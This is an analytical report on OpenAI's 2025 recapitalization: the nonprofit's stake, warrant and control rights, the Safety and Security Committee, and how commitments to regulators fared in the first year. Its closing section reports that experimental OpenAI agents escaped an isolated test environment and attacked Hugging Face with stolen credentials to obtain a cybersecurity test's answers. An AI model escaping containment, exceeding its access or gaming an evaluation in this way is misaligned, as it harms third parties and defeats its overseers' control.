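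The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025. Microsoft received about 27 percent of the PBC, a stake worth around $135 billion. Fortune reports that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including AGI, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. Employees and other investors held 47 percent of the shares. SoftBank approved the rest of its investment and paid it on December 26, which brought its stake to about 11 percent, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

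The nonprofit gave up a small stake in the business, which Reuters had put at about 2 percent in November 2023, and its right to all profits above the caps. In return, it received 26 percent of the PBC's shares, then valued at about $130 billion, and a warrant that may bring it more shares later. This was clearly better than the earlier offers that the press had reported.

| Date | Nonprofit's stake | Share of the company | Nonprofit control |
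|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024, reported | $37.5 billion | About 24% of $157 billion | Ends |
| January 2025, reported | About $30 billion | 9–19%, depending on the valuation | Ends |
| October 2025, actual | About $130 billion, plus a warrant | 26% | Continues in a changed form |

The nonprofit's 26 percent stake was only slightly larger than the 24 percent reported as the first offer a year earlier, so most of the increase in its dollar value came from OpenAI's higher valuation. The larger improvement was that the nonprofit kept control, which it would have given up under the first offer.

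OpenAI said that independent financial advisers had advised the nonprofit's board and that the board had approved the terms unanimously. Its account left out the advisers' names and their valuation of what the nonprofit was giving up. In an ordinary sale, the buyer and seller bargain against each other, but here the nonprofit's board also controlled the business on the other side. Chan Loui had warned a year earlier that the directors might not bargain hard because people saw them as "friendly to Sam Altman." Two watchdog groups have also documented that three directors whom OpenAI counts as independent, Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could benefit from its success. The unanimous approval is therefore weak evidence that the price was fair, though none of this shows that it was too low.

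### The warrant

A warrant is a right to acquire shares later at a set price. The nonprofit's warrant becomes valuable if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. According to OpenAI, the number of shares the nonprofit would receive depends on how far the price is above that threshold when the warrant expires after 15 years.

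Many warrants of this kind pay only the excess over the set price. Suppose the nonprofit has a warrant on 100 shares with a set price of $10. If the share price at expiration is $20, the warrant is worth 100 times the $10 difference, or $1,000, the value of 50 shares. At $11 it is worth $100, or about nine shares, and at $9 it is worth nothing.

OpenAI has not published the number of shares involved. According to Obsolete, The Information reported that the nonprofit could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" if OpenAI reached a valuation of $5 trillion, ten times its valuation at the closing. But a warrant like the one in the example would only just be starting to pay out at $5 trillion. Either the report was imprecise or the warrant has terms that OpenAI has not described.

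Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could lead the nonprofit to favor speed over caution when it judges whether a model is safe to release. It describes the target as a tenfold increase in share price within 15 years, which would reward reaching it early. If only the price at the end of the 15 years counts, the nonprofit gains nothing extra from rushing, and a disaster along the way could make the warrant worthless. The warrant would still give the nonprofit a large financial reason to want very fast growth, as its ordinary shares do.

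The nonprofit's first tax filing since the recapitalization valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The share rights are probably the warrant. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that these assets made the nonprofit the largest charity in the country, and that the nonprofit had begun the year with about $14 million. Nearly all of the new wealth is a claim on a single company, so the nonprofit will have to sell shares, borrow against them or wait for dividends before it can spend much of it.

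### Comparing the old claim with the new one

The exchange may have been unfair even if what the nonprofit received is worth a large sum today, because it gave up a claim that might have become much larger. To compare the two in a simple model, let K be the most that all other holders of capped claims could receive, and let D be all the money the business ever pays its owners.

Under the old terms, the nonprofit would receive almost nothing until total payouts, D, passed K, and D − K after that. Under the new terms, it receives 26% of every dollar paid out, or 0.26D. The two amounts are equal when D − K = 0.26D, so D = K ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35K. The new terms give the nonprofit more than the old ones if payouts are below that level, and less if they are above it.

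The table assumes that K is $1 trillion.

| Total payouts (D) | Old claim (D − K) | New shares (0.26D) | Difference for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion | Gains $130 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $200 billion | $312 billion | Gains $112 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion | About even |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion | Loses $6.4 trillion |

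The nonprofit could lose far more from the exchange than it could gain. Suppose that OpenAI will pay out either $1.2 trillion or $10 trillion. The nonprofit's old claim is worth more on average if the chance of the larger outcome is above about 1.7 percent. If the smaller outcome is $500 billion, the threshold is about 2 percent. To defend the exchange on expected money alone, OpenAI would have to think success on that scale very unlikely, or argue that the model leaves out something important.

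Some forecasts go well beyond $10 trillion. Obsolete valued OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, using the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to the world. If payouts reached that amount and K was $1 trillion, the nonprofit's 26 percent would bring it about $8 trillion, compared with $29.9 trillion under the old terms. The valuation is very speculative, but OpenAI could reach it without dominating the market, as one of Altman's "many great AGI companies." Korinek's estimates run from $1.25 quadrillion to $71 quadrillion, so $30.9 trillion is at most about 2.5 percent of the total. The old claim was valuable largely because nobody could rule out such outcomes.

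The other shareholders receive what the nonprofit loses. Microsoft's old caps limited it to about $104 billion, assuming its 2023 cap had risen once by 2025. Its 27 percent stake is worth more than that once total payouts exceed about $385 billion. If payouts reached $10 trillion, Microsoft would receive $2.7 trillion, about 26 times its old maximum.

### How large was K?

The model depends heavily on K, and the value of $1 trillion is an assumption. The only total with direct evidence is roughly $250–261 billion, under the 2023 terms. OpenAI raised or secured another $46.6 billion in its 2024 and 2025 rounds. If that money had come with Microsoft's 2023 cap of 6x, it would have added about $280 billion to the total.

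| Assumption | K | Break-even payouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 total, as Musk's lawyers give it | $261 billion | $353 billion |
| 2023 total plus the newer money at 6x | $541 billion | $731 billion |
| Assumption in the table above | $1 trillion | $1.35 trillion |

If K was $261 billion, the exchange looks poor for the nonprofit, which would lose from it if total payouts exceeded $353 billion. Investors already valued the company at about $500 billion, so they presumably expected it to pay out more than that eventually. If K was $1 trillion, the nonprofit would lose only if payouts exceeded $1.35 trillion. EconoTimes put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion in November 2026. At that rate, paying out $1.35 trillion would take all of its revenue for 27 years.

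K might also have kept growing. If all the capped claims had increased by 20 percent a year, compounded, $261 billion would have become $1 trillion in a little over seven years. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because only the increase in Microsoft's 2023 cap is well documented. But OpenAI was expected to use up $115 billion in cash through 2029, and large payouts were unlikely before then. The longer they took, the more a rising K would have reduced the nonprofit's claim. This is one of the better arguments for the exchange, though the nonprofit's own board had let OpenAI agree to the increase.

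### Time, dilution and the warrant

The new shares also have an advantage in timing, because the nonprofit can sell some of them or borrow against them long before the business has paid out $1 trillion. If the nonprofit discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a dollar that arrives in 20 years is worth about 15 cents today. In the $10 trillion case, the old claim pays about three and a half times as much as the new shares. At that rate, the two would be worth the same only if the old claim's money arrived about 13 years later on average. A gap that long is possible but not obviously likely, since the old claim would take most of the payouts once the caps were reached.

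New share sales will reduce the nonprofit's percentage unless it buys some of the shares itself. In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion, which it expected to bring its stake to about 13 percent, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). If new shares came to 10 percent of the enlarged company, the nonprofit's 26 percent would fall to 23.4 percent. If buyers pay a fair price, though, the smaller percentage should be worth about as much as before, because their money adds to the company's value. New investors would also have added to K under the old terms.

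The warrant helps the nonprofit in the scenarios where it lost the most, but probably not nearly enough to make up the loss. At payouts of $10 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the nonprofit's share from 26 percent to 90 percent to match its old claim, a difference of $6.4 trillion. Even several hundred billion dollars would cover only a small part of that.

The model also doesn't account for the value of control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Obsolete, called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history and argued that control alone entitled the nonprofit to 20–40 percent of the PBC. That argument is stronger against the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control entirely. Because the nonprofit kept a form of control, it was owed compensation at most for the powers it gave up.

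### Where the nonprofit gained and lost

The nonprofit is better off under the new terms if OpenAI becomes a very large but not extraordinary business. Under the old terms, it could have waited decades for a small payment or nothing. It can also gain if OpenAI eventually fails, provided it sells enough shares while the price is high.

The nonprofit is worse off without the caps if OpenAI becomes one of the most profitable companies in history, which is the case the caps were meant for. The nonprofit would still have trillions of dollars, and it might struggle to spend even that much well. But the money it gave up would go to shareholders, who have no obligation to use it for humanity.

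Not For Private Gain said it would be pleased if the shares and warrant together came close to the expected value of the nonprofit's old claim, based on the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors. Otherwise, it would consider the exchange a loss for the public. To check, an outsider would need those projections, the total of the capped claims in October 2025, the rules for increasing them and the number of shares under the warrant. OpenAI has published none of these.

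## What control has the nonprofit held since October 2025?

The nonprofit stayed in control, as Taylor and Altman had promised in May 2025, but it now controls less. Before the recapitalization, its board could decide any question about the business directly. Now the PBC's own board runs the business. The nonprofit appoints that board, can veto certain changes, and can stop a model's release on safety grounds.

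These powers rest on two agreements with regulators and on the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection in return for nearly the same commitments. Jennings wanted the safety mission to come before the PBC's financial interests, the nonprofit to keep control, and the transaction to treat the nonprofit fairly (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The certificate, which Obsolete obtained and published, includes some of the attorneys general's conditions as rules of the corporation.

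### Class N shares

The nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N shares, which nobody else holds. As long as it keeps them, only the nonprofit can appoint PBC directors, whatever its stake in the company. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still choose the board. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups.

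The nonprofit can remove PBC directors by a vote of its own board alone, and OpenAI says the nonprofit can replace them at any time. Shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the certificate. Shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine.

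Without the one-third limit, investors could have kept removing directors until the nonprofit appointed people they preferred. Even with the limit, a director who wants to stay has some reason to keep large investors happy. But the nonprofit appoints the replacement for any director investors remove.

The nonprofit's ordinary shares also make it hard to win a vote to remove directors. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26 percent against removal, supporters of removal need about 90 percent of the remaining shares. They could not reach that without Microsoft, because employees and other investors together held only 47 percent of all shares at the closing. If the nonprofit sold its stake, it would still appoint the board, as Aguilar and Bracy argue, but its appointees would be easier to remove.

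### Changes that need approval or notice

The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of change. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to some of these changes or to moving either headquarters out of California.

| Change | Nonprofit's written approval | 21 days' notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the PBC's Corporate Governance Guidelines | Required | Not listed |
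| Changing the mission in the PBC's certificate | Required | Required |
| Selling or merging the PBC, or selling material assets | Required | Required if control of the PBC changes |
| Issuing more Class N shares | Required | Not listed separately |
| Creating or issuing other shares that can vote for directors | Required, with exceptions for Class B common shares | Required if it means amending the certificate to weaken Class N rights materially |
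| Changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder | Required | Required if the change is to the certificate and weakens Class N rights materially |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | Not among the six | Required |

One exception for Class B shares lets the PBC issue them to pay for an acquisition, and the other lets it authorize more of them.

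The 21 days begin only when the attorney general has received all the material facts, so a vague letter from OpenAI does not start the notice period. The attorney general can also hire experts to review the proposal and charge the nonprofit for reasonable costs. According to Not For Private Gain, Delaware's terms include the same notice period but do not cover a move out of California. The notice requirement does not let the attorneys general veto a proposal, but it gives them time to negotiate or go to court.

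The six approvals protect the structure more than they direct the business. They do not cover hiring a chief executive, setting prices, signing ordinary contracts or lobbying. If the nonprofit dislikes what the PBC does in these areas, its main recourse is to replace the directors.

### The mission-only rule and the safety committee

Safety and security are the main exception. On these issues, the certificate requires PBC directors to consider only the mission, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." The rule also covers the actions and decisions of Safety and Security Committee (SSC) members. It relies on a section of Delaware law that lets a certificate modify the board's usual authority.

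Under the rule, directors cannot base a decision on shareholders' profits, but they do not always have to choose the safest option. A director could argue in good faith that releasing a model would speed up medical research, or that the revenue would help OpenAI stay ahead of a less careful rival. In the second argument, revenue is a means to the mission, but an outsider might find it hard to tell that argument from ordinary concern for profit.

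The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the nonprofit's board, which gave it its authority in a written consent adopted on September 15, 2024. The SSC oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model's risks fall below OpenAI's own thresholds. The memorandum also calls for a contract between the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation (PBC) that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must give California's attorney general that contract and any material amendments.

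The SSC's chair must be a nonprofit director who does not sit on the PBC's board. The chair can attend all of the PBC's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get, along with anything else they receive about safety and security. The PBC must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research access and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This could matter a great deal to the SSC because its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees.

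In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Stanford Law School professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. He thought the committee's value would depend on who sat on it, how active they were and their connections to OpenAI.

### The three structures compared

The October 2025 restructuring left the nonprofit with much more control than the December 2024 plan would have, but less than it had under the 2019 structure.

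| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Priority of the mission** | Mission ahead of profit in all decisions | At best, PBC directors balance a public benefit against shareholders' interests | Mission alone on safety and security; balancing on other matters |
| **Scope of control** | Nonprofit manages the business through a company it owns | Nonprofit has only a minority shareholder's rights | Nonprofit appoints directors and can remove them, approves six kinds of change and can halt releases through the SSC |
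| **Governance of AGI** | Reserved for the nonprofit | No stated role for the nonprofit | No separate right; the nonprofit relies on the SSC and its power over the board |
| **Outside supervision** | Attorneys general oversee the nonprofit's control of the whole business | Attorneys general oversee a separate charity with no control over the PBC | Attorneys general oversee the nonprofit's use of its remaining powers and OpenAI's compliance with their conditions |

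The nonprofit lost the most control over AGI. Previously, its board was to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI technology. The nonprofit could therefore have kept AGI off the market if that seemed best for humanity. Since October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first.

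Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss," though it accepted that nonprofit governance of AGI would be hard to reconcile with a stock market listing. The SSC could still halt a dangerous AGI system. But a system might work safely and still make its owners too powerful. The Charter warns against concentrating power in this way, but it is unclear whether that would count as a safety or security issue. If it did not, the nonprofit would have to rely on the PBC directors it appoints.

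The comparison with 2019 is less one-sided for outside supervision. The attorneys general have less to supervise because the nonprofit has fewer powers, but they may supervise it more closely. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. The PBC must also publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, and it is usually easier to check whether a company has published a report than whether its directors have been loyal to humanity. The PBC's audit, compensation and nominating committees may contain only independent directors.

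### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the recapitalization closed, every nonprofit director also served on the PBC's board except Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chaired the SSC. A year later the nonprofit had 11 directors. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of that year, all but Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sat on both boards. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) confirmed that he would also serve on the SSC.

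The overlap weakens the nonprofit's power to remove PBC directors. If its board considered dismissing them for neglecting the mission, nine of the 11 people voting would be judging themselves or their colleagues. Not For Private Gain warned that the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" if directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the PBC. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that the arrangement had "a bazillion conflicts of interest."

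OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. This is a reasonable concern, given that the nonprofit's directors complained in 2023 that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them. People on the PBC's board can learn about the business more directly. But Kolter can attend that board's meetings without being a member, and OpenAI planned the same observer role for the second nonprofit-only director. More nonprofit directors could be informed this way, so the need for information does not justify having nine people on both boards.

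The attorneys general accepted the overlap but tried to limit its effects. They required that a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and that anyone on both boards receive annual training in the duties owed to each. The PBC's chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers, so an officer of the business helps teach directors when the mission should come before the business. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent. Employees and managers cannot qualify, but the PBC's own board decides whether anyone else has a relationship that could compromise their judgment.

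Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, gave a stronger answer to the concern about overlap between the boards. He told Obsolete that the nonprofit's directors still owe a duty to the mission, which gives the attorneys general a way to intervene. To do so, an attorney general would need to know why directors acted as they did, but someone on both boards can describe a commercial choice as serving the mission. Not For Private Gain therefore calls for the SSC to record its reasons for important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

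### Decisions outside safety and security

*Not For Private Gain* gives lobbying as an example of a decision that the mission-only rule doesn't cover. Suppose a proposed law would reduce the risks of AI but cost the PBC money. If the PBC's board treats its position on the law as an ordinary business matter, the directors may weigh that cost.

A lot therefore depends on what counts as safety and security, which Aguilar and Bracy note the certificate does not define. The mission-only rule applies to everything SSC members do in that role, so the committee may be able to bring a disputed subject under the rule by acting on it, provided it has authority over that subject.

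The attorneys general made narrower claims about the deal than their critics wanted. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the concessions ensured that charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose and that safety would have priority. Neither he nor Jennings claimed that the mission would come first in every business decision, though their conditions require the nonprofit's directors to further the mission in all their work. If the nonprofit's board thought the PBC was giving shareholders too much weight, it could replace the PBC's directors, but most of the nonprofit's board members are also PBC directors.

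### The Charter and the undisclosed documents

The memorandum requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, which it describes as the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. Delaware's announcement is a little stronger and states that the PBC will use those principles. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got."

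But OpenAI did not write the Charter into the PBC's certificate. Not For Private Gain argues that the promise to stop competing with a safer rival would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate. OpenAI is also not explicitly required to get the nonprofit's approval or give 21 days' notice before changing the Charter's text. The memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address and does not make clear whether the PBC must keep the version that was online in October 2025. If OpenAI rewrote the page, the attorneys general could object that it had broken the deal, but their case would be harder to make than if OpenAI had changed the certificate without approval.

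The SSC's authority is also hard to assess, because OpenAI has not published the September 2024 written consent or the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The memorandum requires that right to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization," but outsiders do not know what that practice was. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to disclose both documents.

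The attorneys general can check more than the public can. California is entitled to the contract and to advance notice of any material change in the SSC's authority. This should make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee without a regulator noticing, but it does not help employees, customers or the public judge whether the committee has enough power. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked for more details about how it would protect the nonprofit's independence.

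### Giving up the Class N shares

The nonprofit's board can also give up the Class N shares. The nonprofit would then lose its exclusive right to appoint PBC directors and its six approval rights, because the memorandum guarantees these only while the nonprofit holds the shares. The mission-only rule and the SSC's contract do not carry the same condition, but the nonprofit could no longer use its approval rights to stop the PBC from rewriting its certificate.

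To give up the shares, the nonprofit's directors would have to show that the decision furthered the mission, and charity law would require fair value for anything the nonprofit transferred. The decision would very likely require 21 days' notice as a change of control of the PBC, though giving up the shares is not itself named among the events that require notice. A charity might have a good reason to give them up, for instance if the business had become harmful and the directors had failed to reform it.

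The greater danger is that investors will ask OpenAI to eliminate the Class N shares, as they once asked it to remove the caps on returns. The nonprofit can sell some of its ordinary stock without OpenAI having to give up the Class N shares. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing.

### A profitable model that the committee wants to delay

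Suppose OpenAI has a new model that it expects to earn $500 million a month. The model's risks are below the thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. The SSC worries that criminals could use the model to break into hospital networks and wants three more months of work on safeguards. The delay would cost OpenAI $1.5 billion in revenue.

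The committee would probably begin by asking for more evidence, which can itself slow a release. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for information. If the evidence did not reassure the members, they could require the three months even though the model had passed OpenAI's own tests.

The SSC could not count the lost $1.5 billion as a harm to shareholders. Executives could argue that a delay would keep a useful product from doctors or let a more reckless company take the lead, and the SSC could consider both arguments because they concern the mission. The nonprofit's stake would give it a financial reason to prefer an early release, but the committee would have to ignore that reason unless the money served the mission.

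The SSC could require the PBC to get its approval before releasing the model. The PBC's directors could not override the committee to protect profits, because the mission-only rule applies to them too. If they released the model anyway, the nonprofit could try to enforce its contract or replace the directors. California's attorney general could take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

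Harm from hacking is clearly a security issue. Suppose instead that the committee objected because the model would put a million people out of work. Executives might reply that this was an economic question outside the SSC's authority. Whether they were right would depend partly on the undisclosed documents. If they were, the PBC's directors could weigh the $1.5 billion against the harm to workers, and the nonprofit could stop them only by changing the board.

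In September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. This was an easier case because the company's Preparedness Framework already required stronger safeguards at that level. The committee's power to go beyond the company's rules matters more when a model passes them.

Investors who opposed the delay could not end it directly. They could try to remove up to a third of the PBC's directors, but they have no vote on who sits on the nonprofit's board or its SSC. They might also find it hard to sue the PBC's directors for ignoring profits if the certificate required the directors to do so.

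The nonprofit's full board could end the delay more easily by replacing the SSC's members. The memorandum guarantees the committee's power to halt a release but not its members' seats. The board could appoint more agreeable members without giving 21 days' notice, as long as the chair sat only on the nonprofit's board. Directors who did this to protect revenue would violate their duty to the mission. But they could say they had lost confidence in the committee's technical judgment, and an attorney general would have to work out whether that was true.

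## Were the 2025 commitments kept in their first year?

OpenAI met the only condition with a fixed deadline, which gave it a year to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. There is no clear proof that it broke any of the others, but outsiders can't check most of them because the evidence is private or the wording is too vague.

In October 2026, a year after the commitments were made, critics published *OpenAI Report Card*, which concluded that OpenAI had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent." Some of the critics' claims go beyond the conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

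| Commitment | First-year result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SSC chair stays off the PBC's board | Met | Zico Kolter chairs the SSC and sits only on the nonprofit's board |
| Second nonprofit-only director within a year | Met, on the more natural reading | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| Majority of independent PBC directors | Probably met | The PBC's board judges its own members |
| Annual public report on the mission | Unclear | No report seems to have drawn press coverage |
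| "Robust" conflict-of-interest policies | Cannot be judged | The condition sets no test |
| Yearly training for directors on both boards | Cannot be judged | Training happens in private |
| Regular meetings with California's attorney general | Cannot be judged | Meetings happen in private |
| Staff and resources for the nonprofit on request | Cannot be judged | The nonprofit's requests are not public |

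### Three new directors

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board on September 9, seven weeks before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation linked his appointment to the commitments it had made to the two attorneys general.

The two states worded this condition differently. Delaware wanted at least two nonprofit directors, counting the SSC's chair, to be off the PBC's board within a year, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, one of the people on both boards should have left the PBC's board, and Christiano does not count. If it means in office when the year ended, he does. Delaware's wording supports the second reading, but only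 the first would have required the overlap between the boards to shrink. Under the second, OpenAI could comply simply by enlarging the nonprofit's board.

OpenAI had also increased the overlap between the nonprofit's board and the PBC's board in July, when it added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both. If all three newcomers had joined only the nonprofit's board, four of its 11 directors, rather than two, would have had no seat on the PBC's board.

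The last-minute appointment was the bare minimum in number, as critics said, but Christiano is a stronger choice than that description suggests. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with expertise in safety and security, since the nonprofit can still veto decisions in those areas. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. He is keeping that job but will recuse himself there from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

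In his statement on joining, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and he wanted people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

The condition on independent directors is hard to judge by that standard. If the PBC's board consists of the nine people who sit on both boards, five of them must be independent. Altman cannot count as independent, because he runs the company. Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi have business ties to OpenAI. If all three failed the test, the remaining five would still be a majority, but disqualifying one more would end it. Under the condition, the PBC's own board decides who is independent, so OpenAI could comply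 with the wording even if an outsider applying a stricter test found no independent majority.

### Commitments that leave little trace

The PBC's promise to report publicly on its mission every year was a real concession, because Delaware does not require an ordinary PBC to report to the public. No such report seems to have drawn press coverage by early December 2026. OpenAI may have published one quietly, or it may argue that "at least annually" gives it until the end of the calendar year. It published a good deal about security incidents that autumn, but the public can't judge from those accounts whether OpenAI is making AGI benefit humanity.

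OpenAI also agreed to keep taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers. This condition would be hard to break because almost any measure would satisfy it. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection. The attorneys general could find that OpenAI had treated young users badly without finding that it had broken this condition.

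The regular meetings with California's attorney general were supposed to give his office "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. Nobody outside OpenAI and his office knows how those meetings have gone. By November, though, his office was accusing OpenAI in court of withholding information about a major security failure.

### Directors' outside interests

Since "robust" conflict-of-interest policies have no agreed measure, the best test is how OpenAI handles actual conflicts. Evidence from Musk's lawsuit brought several to light in 2026. According to the report card:

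- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the October 2025 agreement. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras.
- Altman had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company, while OpenAI was in talks to buy power from it.
- Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI.

Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion. A chief executive with no equity in OpenAI can still gain from its spending if he owns part of its suppliers.

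The critics describe these dealings as "a pattern of self-dealing," but their evidence shows only that conflicts existed, not that anyone handled them improperly. A company can buy from a director's business if the director discloses the interest and stays out of the decision, and the price is fair. To judge the Cerebras contract, an outsider would need to know who approved it, whether D'Angelo and Altman took part, and what other suppliers would have charged. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. These inquiries may answer such questions, but they are not themselves findings of wrongdoing.

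### A rich charity with few employees

Taylor chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the business it oversees. Not For Private Gain had urged the nonprofit to appoint a chief executive who was independent of the PBC and knew enough about safety to oversee it, and argued that Altman should be ineligible. The attorneys general did not require this.

The nonprofit seems to have had almost no staff for months after the recapitalization. At Musk's trial in May 2026, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was not aware of any full-time employees there before March 2026. JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises* reports that Nadella also could not identify any grants, research or open-source technology the nonprofit had produced. Musk's lawyers used this to argue that the nonprofit was a shell.

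Nadella runs a company that invested in the business, so his not knowing of any employees is weak evidence that there were none. His account was also incomplete, because the nonprofit did make grants in 2025. But the rest of it fits other evidence. The nonprofit had moved all its employees into the for-profit after 2019, and Slashdot quotes a New York Times report that the nonprofit hired more staff during 2026. If it had no full-time employees until March, the SSC spent at least four months under the new structure without nonprofit staff to work for it. Its part-time members would have had to rely on the company they were overseeing or on outside experts.

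The 2025 grants came to about $41 million, shared among more than 200 organizations, or around $200,000 each. That is less than 0.2% of the $25 billion OpenAI pledged in October 2025 for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The comparison is a little unfair, because the pledge had no timetable and only two months of 2025 remained when OpenAI made it. Most of the $41 million probably came from a separate $50 million fund that OpenAI announced in September 2025.

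Giving was due to rise in 2026. In *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*, Russell mentions a plan to invest $1 billion a year in Alzheimer's research, child safety and other causes. At that rate, the $25 billion would take 25 years. As a public charity, the nonprofit is exempt from the American rule that most private foundations must distribute about 5 percent of their assets each year, which on its $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. Nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI stock, but it could still easily pay for a few dozen experts to help the SSC.

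The memorandum does not require the nonprofit to staff and resource the SSC properly, although the report card states that it does. The closest clause lets the nonprofit demand staff and resources from the PBC but does not oblige it to demand any for the SSC. Not For Private Gain had recommended full-time staff and consulting experts for the SSC, and OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed whether the SSC has either.

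### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a supposedly isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

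A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general then opened inquiries, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who had agreed to the 2025 conditions, announced an investigation in September and sued both the nonprofit and the PBC on November 16.

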